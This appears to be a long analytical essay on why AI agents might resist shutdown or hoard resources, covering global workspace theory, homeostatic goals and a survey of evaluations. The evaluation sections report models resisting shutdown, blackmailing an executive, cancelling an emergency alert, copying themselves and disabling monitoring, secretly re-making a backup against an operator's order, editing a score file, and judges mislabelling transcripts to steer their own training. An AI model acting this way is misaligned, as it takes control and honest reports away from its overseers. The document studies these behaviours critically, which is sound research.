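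The model's behaviour is better evidence. It never attempted blackmail in 180 trials, but "fake" and "fictional" had appeared in the J-space. The researchers removed the directions for words of this kind and ran another 180 trials. The model then called the scenario a test in 3% of trials, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 trials. In some of those 13, it concluded that blackmail was its only viable option, so it had some reason to avoid shutdown, whether a drive, a means to another goal or part of a role it had adopted. In most of the other 167, it declined on ethical grounds. All 180 trials used the same altered workspace, so the workspace alone doesn't explain why the model sometimes chose blackmail.

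A training experiment separates the workspace from an agent's values more clearly. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give thoughtful ethical answers if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then had it report, without interruption, on the progress of a task in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and made one up. On a scale from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting it as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the J-space, and removing the directions for such words raised the score to 0.22. Training had made the model more honest by changing which concepts reached the workspace, with no change to its architecture. Different training could presumably fill the same workspace with worse aims.

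### A workspace without a self

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research. They think the J-space meets their requirement that selected information be available throughout the system, and that it shows preliminary signs of self-monitoring. But they expect Claude's representation of itself to be very different from a person's. Claude has no body that occupies a particular place and produces signals of pleasure or pain. It also has no lasting memory of events, because a conversation doesn't change the connections in its network. They say Claude largely lacks the self-sustaining activity of a brain and only reacts to input, although the text it writes becomes new input. They conclude that it probably has no sense of being the same self over time.

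If fear of death depends on a sense of continuing over time, as theories of bodily selfhood suggest, Claude is less likely to have that fear. But an agent can continue a task without that sense. An office robot could write "nine letters left" in a file before its memory was cleared, then read the note the next day and carry on. It wouldn't have to think of itself as having written the note. If it treated the remaining letters as its current job, being switched off would still interfere with that job.

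Gurnee and colleagues found that a workspace can exist before anything like a self. They compared the finished Claude with its base model, which had been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. Both read a message from someone who had taken 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and whose pain had gone. Partway through the message, the finished model's J-space contained "unsafe" and "dangerous", while the base model's contained "pain", "now" and "feels". The base model's workspace didn't yet favour the assistant's point of view. The researchers compare this to the loss of a sense of self that people report in meditation or after taking psychedelic drugs.

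Murray Shanahan, who had earlier designed a robotic system with a global workspace, argued in *Satori Before Singularity* (2012) that human thought has a built-in commitment to dividing subject from object, and that an AI without our biological heritage could overcome it. Satori is a Zen term for awakening. Such an AI might outgrow attachment to a self, and so lose one reason to want to survive.

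The base model makes this speculation a little more plausible, because it shows that a workspace doesn't have to come with a settled point of view. But developers are doing the opposite of what Shanahan imagined. Their models start without a consistent self, and further training gives them one. An agent that lost its attachment to a self would also lose only its built-in drive to keep running, and unfinished work would still give it a reason to do so.

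### Language agents and the factor of ten

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that repeatedly call a language model and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues, who created a simulated town called Smallville. Each resident had a written backstory and a growing record of observations, which a language model used to plan the resident's day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes. Sam sought office because he had that goal, not because of his architecture, which every resident shared.

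Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first claim that language agents come close to satisfying global workspace theory, and that simple changes would make them satisfy it fully. If the theory is right, the modified agents might be conscious. This claim relies on a permissive reading of the theory. The two argue, for example, that a workspace need not be small, because a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would not become unconscious. But Dehaene and Naccache treat limited capacity as one of the signatures of conscious access.

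The second claim is about safety. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that the development of language agents should reduce estimates of the risk of losing control of human-level AI by about a factor of ten. They give three main reasons:

- **Designers can state the goal in words.** In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It flipped the brick over instead. A language agent would know that this isn't what "stack" means.
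- **The agent can tell means from ends.** If its goal is to open chests, it will understand that it has no use for more keys than there are chests.
- **People can read its plans.** They could notice a plan to seek power and disable the agent before it acted.

To show what this might mean in numbers, they start from Carlsmith's estimates and reduce three of the four probabilities, first by a lot and then more modestly:

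| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Smaller reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similar unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

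The large reductions divide the total risk by about 200, and the smaller ones divide it by about 5. The philosophers' factor of ten lies between these, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. It also has little to do with the workspace, because an agent with an equally good workspace but unreadable goals would get none of the benefit.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that the underlying language model might develop goals of its own and hide them. They reply that nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. The model's weights also stay the same while the agent runs, so the model could pursue a secret long-term plan only by writing it into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

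They were right that developers would build many agents on language models, and clear instructions do sometimes help, as they did in Google DeepMind's shutdown tests. But developers also train the underlying models with rewards, which brings back the problem that goals in plain English were supposed to avoid. Gurnee and colleagues describe several examples from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file containing the score, much like flipping the Lego brick. In another test, it had a second agent approve one of its actions and then treated this as human approval. Rules in plain English can also fail, as they did when Schlatter and colleagues told models not to interfere with shutdown.

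Newer evidence also weakens the reply about hidden goals. In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 had information that it was an agent with email access and that someone planned to decommission it. The J-space shows that a model can evaluate options without writing them down. While Opus 4.6 was writing the false scores, "manipulation" appeared on the lens's list. Someone who read only the agent's written plan could miss such a consideration.

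Part of the reply is still correct. An agent must store any plan that has to outlast the text its model is currently processing, and people can inspect the agent's files. Models also handle difficult reasoning better when they write out their steps, and tools like the Jacobian lens can reveal some of what they leave out. Language agents are therefore probably easier to supervise than agents whose goals and plans are entirely unreadable. That justifies lowering the estimated risk somewhat, but the behaviour of agents in 2026 doesn't support lowering it by as much as a factor of ten.

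### Consciousness and risk

Global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness, so giving an AI system a workspace can raise the fear that it will become conscious and turn on its makers. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen (2025) argues that this fear confuses consciousness, meaning subjective experience, with intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An existing AI system made conscious without any change in its abilities would be no better at harming people than before. VanRullen quotes Russell's similar argument that if an analysis of a program shows that running it will destroy humanity, learning that it will also be conscious doesn't change the prediction.

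This is convincing about ability, but consciousness might also affect what a system wants. A machine that suffered when switched off would have a reason to prevent the shutdown, even if it had no work to finish. However, that motive would come from the suffering, and a system could be conscious without suffering. VanRullen notes that a machine's experience need not be pleasant or unpleasant. Global workspace theory is about which contents become conscious, and it gives no reason to expect that being switched off would be painful.

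VanRullen accepts that consciousness could affect the risk indirectly. A conscious AI might feel empathy for people and so be less willing to harm them, though VanRullen acknowledges that humans, who are conscious, have created most existential threats so far. Consciousness could also increase the risk if people failed to recognise it and mistreated an otherwise harmless system.

The remaining possibility is that some advanced abilities require the same mechanisms as consciousness. Developers who wanted those abilities would then build the mechanisms, whether they meant to or not. The J-space, a workspace-like structure, gives this idea some support because it formed during ordinary training and the model reasoned much worse without it. This is evidence only about the mechanism, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. If the idea is right, more conscious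 systems would tend to be more dangerous because they would also be more capable. A workspace would then be a sign that a system could pursue a bad goal effectively, but it wouldn't show whether the system had such a goal.

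## Whether goals with a set point limit the search for resources

A workspace can help an agent pursue its goal, but how many resources the agent gathers also depends on the kind of goal. In the standard argument, an agent can always use a little more money, computing power or certainty. Bodies seem to work differently. A cold person wants to get back to about 37°C, and reaching 42°C would be dangerous. A set-point goal is a goal of this kind, to keep a quantity near a target instead of making it as large as possible. If animals get by with set-point goals, an artificial agent that had them might also stop when it had enough.

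### Homeostasis and allostasis

*Resilience and active inference* (Miller, Albarracin et al., 2022) describes homeostasis as a controlled return to set points. Allostasis adjusts the set points themselves in anticipation of the body's needs. When blood sugar drops, burning fat is homeostatic, while having a quick snack is allostatic. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* (Stephan, Manjaly et al., 2016) describes a hierarchy of set points. An animal about to fight or flee may temporarily raise its target for blood pressure to meet the more important target of keeping its body intact.

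*Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) points out that living systems constantly use up energy, so an animal needs a continuing supply of food to keep its temperature steady. An animal that can anticipate a shortage also has a reason to gather food before it is hungry. Although the set point limits the animal's temperature, it may not limit how much food the animal gathers.

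### A reward for getting closer to the target

Homeostatic reinforcement learning turns set points into a reward that an agent can learn from. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start with the agent's drive, which measures how far its internal state H is from the set point H*:

D(H) = (the sum of |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

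Each hᵢ is one regulated quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, and n and m set how steeply the drive rises with distance. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the resulting reduction in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the office robot regulates only its battery, with a set point of 10 units, and that n is 4 and m is 2. The drive is then the square of the battery's distance from the set point. When the battery is empty, the first unit of charge reduces the drive from 100 to 81, a reward of 19. The second unit gives a reward of 17 and the tenth only 1. The eleventh overshoots the set point and gives a reward of −1. The rewards shrink because n is larger than m. If the two were equal, each unit would give the same reward until the robot reached the set point.

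The robot can't come out ahead by draining its battery just to recharge it. It loses 100 in reward going from full to empty and gains 100 by recharging, but the loss comes first and the robot discounts later rewards. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that maximises reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations from the set point. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly suggests thinking of animals as foraging for ways to regulate their internal state rather than for reward itself.

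The same reward can teach an agent to act before it moves away from its set point. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents also learned to warm up early, because this kept them closer to the set point overall.

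In another simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units away from their set point and could move one unit up or down at a time. On average they converged on the set point, and none strayed more than 61 units from it in 1,500 trials. This is good evidence that agents can learn to keep to a set point by trial and error. But these agents changed their internal state directly and had nothing to store, so the simulation couldn't show whether they would hoard.

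The limit also depends on the reward containing nothing but drive reduction. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for tasty food that doesn't depend on need, and their simulated agents settle above the set point. With the squared distance used above and a bonus of 4 per unit, an agent that judged each unit separately would stop two units above the set point. If the drive were the distance itself, each unit past the set point would reduce the reward by only 1, so with the same bonus the agent would never stop.

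### How much to keep in reserve

Suppose the office robot's only goal is to keep its battery near the set point, and it normally charges from the wall. The power may fail, and the robot can prepare by collecting spare batteries that each last one hour. The chance that a power failure outlasts r spares is 0.5^r. The effort of finding and storing each spare is as bad for the robot as an extra 0.01 risk of running out.

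| Spare batteries | Chance that the failure outlasts them | Total, including storage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.081 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.076 |
| 7 | 0.008 | 0.078 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.084 |

The robot stops at six spares because the sixth reduces the risk by 0.016, which is more than it costs, but the seventh would reduce it by only 0.008, which is less than it costs. Even the hundredth spare would reduce the risk very slightly, so if spares were free, the robot would never have a reason to stop, although its battery would stay at the set point throughout.

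A robot built to deliver as many letters as possible would have reason to collect batteries both to deliver more letters and to protect itself from power failures. A set-point goal removes the first reason but leaves the second. It may strengthen the second, because Keramati and Gutkin's agents are risk-averse. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, being 5 units short for certain gives a drive of 25, while an even chance of being 10 units short or exactly on target gives an average drive of 50. A robot like this would give up something to make its supply more reliable.

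How much the robot hoards depends on the cost of storage and on how long failures tend to last. If each spare cost 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the robot would collect 13. That number is still modest because long failures are so rare in the example. If the chance of a failure outlasting r spares were 1/(1 + r), the robot would stop at 9 spares at the higher cost and 99 at the lower one. Making it a hundred times worse to run out would have the same effect as cutting the storage cost from 0.01 to 0.0001, because the cost is measured relative to the harm of running out.

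Animals have to carry their fat and guard their food stores, but money in a bank account and copies of a program are very easy to keep. The moderation of animals is therefore a poor guide to what software would do. People have the same kind of bodies as other animals, yet some accumulate fortunes. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, money becomes rewarding because the agent learns that it leads to things like food. The theory includes a set point for hunger but none for money.

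A designer could give the reserve its own target. Suppose the robot should keep four spare batteries and receives a penalty equal to the square of the number of extras. If the penalty for running out of power is 1 and storage carries no penalty, the robot stops at four. If the penalty for running out is 1,000, it stops at seven, because the fifth, sixth and seventh spares each lower the risk of running out enough to justify the penalty for excess. A set point therefore limits hoarding only when storing resources carries a penalty or the resources have their own target, and in either case the penalty must be large enough relative to the harm of running out.

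### Making sure of enough

Critics of set-point goals argue that an agent with such a goal may still take extreme measures to make sure it has met it. Suppose a robot's only goal is to have exactly 100 envelopes in a tray. It counts 100, but it might have miscounted, or someone might take one. A second count would make it a little more certain, and so would a camera, a lock and a guard on the door. The robot can nearly always do more to raise the probability that it has the right number, even when it needs no more envelopes.

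One reply is to penalise effort. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the tray will hold 100 envelopes in the morning. Guarding it all night would raise this to 99.9%, a gain of 0.009. If the penalty for a night's guarding is 0.05, the robot won't do it. But it might write a program to watch the tray through the building's cameras and lock the doors whenever anyone approached. If the penalty for writing the program is only 0.001, the robot will write it and leave the guarding to the program. The designer can count the program's effort as the robot's own, so that the penalty again exceeds the gain, but the robot then has to recognise everything it sets in motion as its own doing.

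Another option is to let the robot accept any plan with, say, at least a 95% chance of success. The robot then wouldn't need to guard the tray, but it could still do so, because plans that include guarding also meet the threshold. The threshold works better when combined with a penalty for effort, so that the robot picks the plan that meets the threshold with the least effort.

Time limits help too. If the envelopes only have to be there at six o'clock, the robot has nothing to protect at seven, much as LeCun said that the coffee robot's reason to survive would end with its task. A deadline also limits the reserves worth having. If the robot's shift lasts eight hours and each spare battery covers one hour, a ninth spare is useless even if it is free. But set-point goals often have no end. For example, someone has to keep a greenhouse at 20°C every night. A set point can therefore limit how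 much an agent needs while giving it a permanent reason to stay on. The designer can divide such a job into shifts, as long as the robot has no preference about who works the next one.

Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, considers it most important to give an agent several goals that it has to balance. If each goal has diminishing returns, a robot that is nearly certain it has met its goal for envelopes gains more by working on a goal it has neglected. This is a good reason to expect less extreme behaviour, but a robot with helpers might be able to guard the tray and pursue its other goals too.

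The way the goals combine also matters. Suppose the robot has a second set point, for following the caretaker's instructions, and is 3 units away from it. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula with n = 4 and m = 2, correcting this is worth 9 if the battery is on target, but only 0.40 if the battery is 10 units short. The formula has this feature because a strong need in animals tends to suppress unrelated ones, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. In a robot, it would mean that following instructions counted least when the battery was furthest below target. Setting n to 2 and m to 1 avoids this problem, because the drives then add up and following the instructions is worth 9 whatever the battery level.

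### Language models with targets

A designer can write a set point into a prompt, but the model may not keep to it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each step, the model read the current level of a quantity and chose how much to consume. Consumption raised the level, and random fluctuations moved it up or down. The target was 100, and each task had ten runs of 100 steps.

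Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to regulate, but in some runs with two independent quantities, each model let one quantity rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini regulated both well for about 40 steps, then kept consuming more of the second until it was 227 above target. In another run, it raised its consumption of the second quantity by five units at a time, with a few pauses, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99. That quantity ended 10,978 above its target, while the first stayed within about ten units of its own.

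In another task, which had no targets, the model divided ten units between two goals at each step. Both goals had diminishing returns, so an even split was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first goal from step 11 on and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in their summary of the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that an explicit hint to balance the goals helped a lot but didn't eliminate such failures. Models usually didn't recover once they had started to fail.

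Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models fall back on maximising a single quantity or copy their own recent actions. The tasks also rewarded consumption itself, like the bonus for tasty food. That bonus might explain a small overshoot, but the overall reward fell as a quantity moved far from its target, so a model maximising its reward would have stopped. Copying fits the most extreme run better, because a model that has just written 15, 20, 25 and 30 is likely to write 35 next, regardless of its instructions.

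*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) provides some support for this explanation in newer models. In a stock-trading simulation, most of them kept to their assigned goal, even under pressure to abandon it. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, the models often continued the drift.

The runaway consumption resembles hoarding, but it gained the models nothing they could use later and made them worse at their task, so it isn't power-seeking. It still weakens the case for set points as a safety measure, because a set point doesn't limit an agent that loses track of it. The models are small and old, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the published runs to illustrate failures and don't report how often those failures occurred.

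Tests that discourage resource use would be closer to the battery example. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes one with a heater and a fan. Five language models had to follow a changing target temperature for about six hours, choosing new settings every minute. In some runs, the prompt also told them in plain English to use the heater or the fan as little as possible. Adding a fuel store that the model could fill in advance would turn this into a test of hoarding.

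### Agents that can run out

An agent's behaviour can also depend on its reserves when it has no set point. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximise only their total reward over a fixed number of rounds. Each agent has a budget that grows with rewards and shrinks with losses, and the agent has to stop if the budget reaches zero.

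They prove that the agent's behaviour depends on its budget and the time left. When its budget is low and many rounds remain, it tends to choose the action most likely to let it survive, even if another action has a higher expected reward. If few rounds remain, it tends to gamble, because it can't lose more than it has. With a large enough budget, it ignores survival and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The budget it needs to do this shrinks as the end approaches, so a deadline creates a point at which the agent has enough, even if it was never given a target.

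One of their examples is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so on average it pays nothing. A player who starts with $1 can lose only that dollar on the first flip. If the player makes the best choices afterwards, the expected final amounts are:

| Rounds | Silver coin first | Gold coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
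| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

The better strategy is to choose silver and stay in when the game lasts ten rounds, but to gamble on gold when it lasts three. Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models on both versions. All five chose silver for ten rounds. For three rounds, the three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose gold, while the other two still chose silver. The reasoning models also switched to silver when told to answer quickly. These results, which the researchers describe as qualitative only, suggest that the reasoning models could work out when staying in the game was the better choice. A fixed preference for staying in would have led them to choose silver every time.

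The gambling creates a problem for anyone who wants to control an agent by limiting its resources. A company's trading agent might be $10 from closure with one trade left, and the company would have to pay any further losses. The agent loses the same $10 whether the trade goes slightly or disastrously wrong. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a larger penalty for disaster has no effect on such an agent, because a disaster already takes everything it has. The company would instead have to make a safe trade more rewarding, which works only if some available trade carries no risk of disaster.

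## What tests and incidents show about AI systems

Language models are useful test cases because they can plan and use tools but did not evolve and have no bodies to maintain. The rival views lead to different expectations about them.

If survival is just a means to a task, a model should resist shutdown only while it has something left to do. That kind of resistance is consistent with the views of Zador, LeCun and Jaeger, but they wouldn't expect a model to value staying on for its own sake. A model that imitates the people who wrote its training text may act as if it feared death, or like a loyal servant or a hero who dies for others, depending on the role its prompt suggests. Kulveit and colleagues expected models to start steering the world as the loop between their outputs and inputs closed. A model that suspects it is being tested may do whatever it thinks the testers want.

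A model that resists shutdown once could be doing so for almost any of these reasons. To tell them apart, researchers have to change one thing at a time and see whether the resistance changes too:

| Change to the test | If staying on is a means to the task | If the model has a built-in drive to stay on | If the model is playing a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Depends on the role |
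| Another system will finish the task equally well | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Depends on the role |
| The prompt suggests a different character | Little change | Little change | Resistance may change a lot |

A model could also learn a built-in drive from human text. Its resistance would then have the same origin as role-play but would persist whatever character the model played.

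### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Schlatter and colleagues gave Palisade's maths test to thirteen models and counted a model as resisting if it kept answering problems after it should have shut down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when they had no instruction about shutdown.

When the user's message told the models to allow shutdown, the rate of shutdown resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the message added that the models should comply even if shutdown interfered with their work. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Some other versions of the prompt worked much less well.

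A strong drive to survive should not depend this much on wording. The pattern looks more like a conflict over which instruction takes priority, the one to finish the problems or the one to shut down. Google DeepMind's researchers tested this directly by sending the shutdown instruction only after the models had submitted their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500. This result, the first comparison in the table, favours the view that the models had stayed on to finish the task.

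Gemini sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. When it had been warned in advance to comply, it raised this possibility in 89% of the runs in which it didn't comply at once. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from Gemini interpreting the notice as something the testers wanted it to get round.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that the models Palisade tested resisted shutdown more when told that they would never run again. This seems to point towards a drive for self-preservation, but a model that cared only about its task would also have more reason to resist a permanent shutdown, which removes any chance of returning to the unfinished problems. Google DeepMind's models accepted permanent deletion, but only under instructions that had already put shutdown first. A better test would wait until the work was done,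 then tell some models that the shutdown was temporary and others that it was permanent, since only a model that cared about its own future would treat the two differently.

A Palisade researcher has since agreed that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, not from a general wish to survive. Chin reports Palisade's suggestion that this drive might come from training. Developers reward models for correct final answers to maths and coding problems, which may teach the models to work around anything that prevents them from reaching an answer. If so, the models do have a built-in drive to finish tasks, and staying on is a means to that end.

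Thorstad doubts that the study says much about catastrophe, because it used a single task in which nobody could be seriously harmed and most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4. Thorstad suggests that the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. That is a fair reading of how common the behaviour was, but a model that obeys a clear order to shut down may still have inferred that staying on would help it, and given the order priority. The order also covers only shutdown, so the same reasoning could lead a model to take some other unwanted step that nobody thought to forbid.

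### Agents facing replacement

Gurnee and colleagues used a blackmail scenario from a 2025 Anthropic study with Sonnet 4.5. In the scenario, an executive with a secret affair plans to shut the model down. According to Chin's summary of the study, the researchers gave each of sixteen models from several companies an ordinary business task and deliberately removed the less harmful ways for it to reach its goal.

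Many models tried blackmail. Fortune (2025) compared leading models and reported the lowest rate, 79%, for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the executive was in mortal danger and the model could cancel the emergency alert. According to Lawfare, the models cancelled it about 60% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 94% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement.

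The high rates in these scenarios don't show why the models acted, because most of the models had both a goal to protect and a threat to their operation. Anthropic's researchers therefore tested a version that kept the threat but gave the model no explicit goal. The model read that its replacement had exactly the same priorities and would perform better. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail, even though a system that resists shutdown only to achieve its goal, like Russell's coffee robot, would have no reason to resist such a replacement.

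This is the study's best evidence against the idea that models protect themselves only to finish a task, but it is not clear evidence of a survival drive. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others argued that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for the company. Some didn't believe that the replacement shared their priorities, or distrusted the executive because of the affair. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the set-up.

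The prompt may also have supplied part of the motive. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes a comment by Wyatt Walls about a test which suggested that the self-preservation depended on a single line telling the model to consider its ability to continue pursuing its goals. Combined with news of the model's shutdown and a secret that could prevent it, this line provides most of the plot of a thriller, and the model may continue the story. The behaviour could still cause harm, since people who write prompts for real agents will also include careless lines.

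A drive to survive should also produce milder behavior. A model with such a drive might ask to stay on, or offer to do another job, in scenarios with no secret to exploit. Researchers could count these requests with and without the line about continuing to pursue goals. This would be more informative than counting more blackmail attempts, because a model can have such a drive and still refuse to blackmail anyone.

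In tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring more often when it was given a strongly worded goal. As Chin describes the tests, o1 received such a goal and then found messages saying that its developers would soon replace it. It tried to copy itself in about 2% of tests and to disable its monitoring in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable its monitoring in less than 1%. That drop is consistent with a model protecting a goal it has been told to prioritise. Apollo presented these as tests of whether o1 could scheme, and did not claim to measure how often it would do so in normal use.

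### The same scenarios with newer models

The most capable models of 2026 rarely attempt blackmail in these scenarios. Chin reports that Anthropic trained Claude on examples of its safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI, which cut blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. More recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. In a later test of 22 models from nine developers, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models took the harmful option 0% to 1% of the time under every instruction, including when told that no human would review their actions, while DeepSeek V3.2 took it up to 100% of the time in the lethal scenario.

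These results count against the idea that a more capable agent will inevitably act to preserve itself. They also give some support to imitation as an explanation, because stories about a better-behaved AI character helped change how Claude behaved when its operation was threatened. But these scenarios are familiar to both developers and their models. In the J-space experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after the researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Chin adds that in the 2025 study, Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it reasoned that the situation was real.

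Suspecting a test can therefore make a model's behaviour better or worse. It seems to have made Claude behave better in the blackmail scenario, where the right answer was obvious, and it probably made Gemini more defiant in the maths test, where defeating the shutdown notice looked like part of the challenge. Researchers therefore cannot correct for this effect by assuming that real behaviour is always worse than test behaviour.

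In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in simulated workplaces. One of their cases looks more like a wish to survive than anything in the maths test. They based it on a real incident in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. In the simulation, Gemini played an agent instructed to comply gracefully with shutdown. The operator asked the agent to close its outstanding contributions, write a final post and send a summary.

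Gemini's reasoning began, "First, I need to back myself up. I can't risk being deleted." It copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make more copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it removed the visible request and secretly made another copy. None of this helped with the three closing jobs, so it is hard to explain as a means to its assigned task.

Role-play could explain why Gemini made secret copies. Agents of this kind often run with a file that describes the model as more than a chatbot and as becoming someone, and a model given that role may act as if it has a life to lose. The case is also a single transcript from a search designed to find failures. The evidence for a learned drive would be much stronger if Gemini still made secret copies over many runs in which the agent was described as a plain office tool.

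### Agents that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language model agents on a grid modelled on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food. Moving and waiting both used energy, and an agent that ran out died. The prompt listed the available actions, including sharing energy, reproducing and killing another agent to take its energy, but gave no goal.

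In the harshest version, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami also ran this version with an added sentence in which they told the model it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack when told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
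| Claude 3.5 Haiku and four other models | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of the original trials, although it was also short of energy. If training on human text gives every model a survival instinct, it was weak in most of these models.

Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o attacked less in the "game" because its original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. The result could equally mean that GPT-4o had been playing the role of a desperate creature and that one sentence gave it a different role. The percentages also imply only six trials per condition, with attacks falling from five to one. If the sentence had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

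The rest of the prompt invited the model to play a living thing by listing the agent's parent and descendants and asking for its "thoughts and feelings". When food was plentiful, GPT-4o mini agents reproduced so readily that their population grew exponentially. Imitation explains this, because creatures in such simulations are supposed to reproduce. Neither a survival drive nor an assigned task does, since reproducing cost 150 units of energy and did nothing to keep the parent alive. Masumori and Ikegami themselves trace the behaviour to survival-oriented reasoning in human writing.

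The researchers then told the agents to fetch treasure from the north. When the route was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied every time, but when it crossed a poison zone, their compliance fell to 33%. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time on both routes.

The agents may have held back because of the task rather than to survive, since the prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would die soon. An agent that expected to die before reaching the treasure had a reason to hold back even if it cared only about the treasure. The agents that always complied advanced about 7 steps in the poison version, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so that expectation may have been right. Letting the agent deliver the treasure before the poison took effect would separate the two motives. An agent that cared only about the task would then walk into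 the poison, while one with a survival drive would still hesitate.

### Protecting values and other models

Another part of the instrumental convergence argument is that agents have reason to protect their goals from change, and some of the clearest 2026 results concern this claim. Lynch and colleagues found goal-protecting behaviour when they asked models to grade other models.

Each judge read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on moral grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The judge had only to label whether the model had followed its operator's instruction, and the right answer was always no. A sentence about how developers would use the answer differed between versions. In one version, a truthful label would help train future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, labelling a transcript as compliant would make future models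 refuse more.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time in the first version and 17% in the reversed one. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74% and 3%. The transcripts and the right answer stayed the same, so the expected effect on training must have caused most of the errors. Some of the judges' reasoning explicitly mentioned this effect, and one Opus 4.8 judge described the truthful label as training future versions of itself.

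This result is much better controlled than most in this area, and it fits the idea of acting as a means to an end. The judges accepted a small dishonesty to protect a value they already had. But that value was a reluctance to do harm, which Anthropic had presumably trained into them, and the judges' own operation was never at stake. An agent can evidently protect its values without caring whether it keeps running.

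The result may not apply to every developer's models. In the first version, GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label 11% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1%, but Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts that involved Claude models' values. Clearer definitions cut Mythos Preview's errors to 7%, mostly because it declined to give a label. Given an explicit option to decline, most judges used it, but Claude models still gave the wrong label in 4% to 27% of cases.

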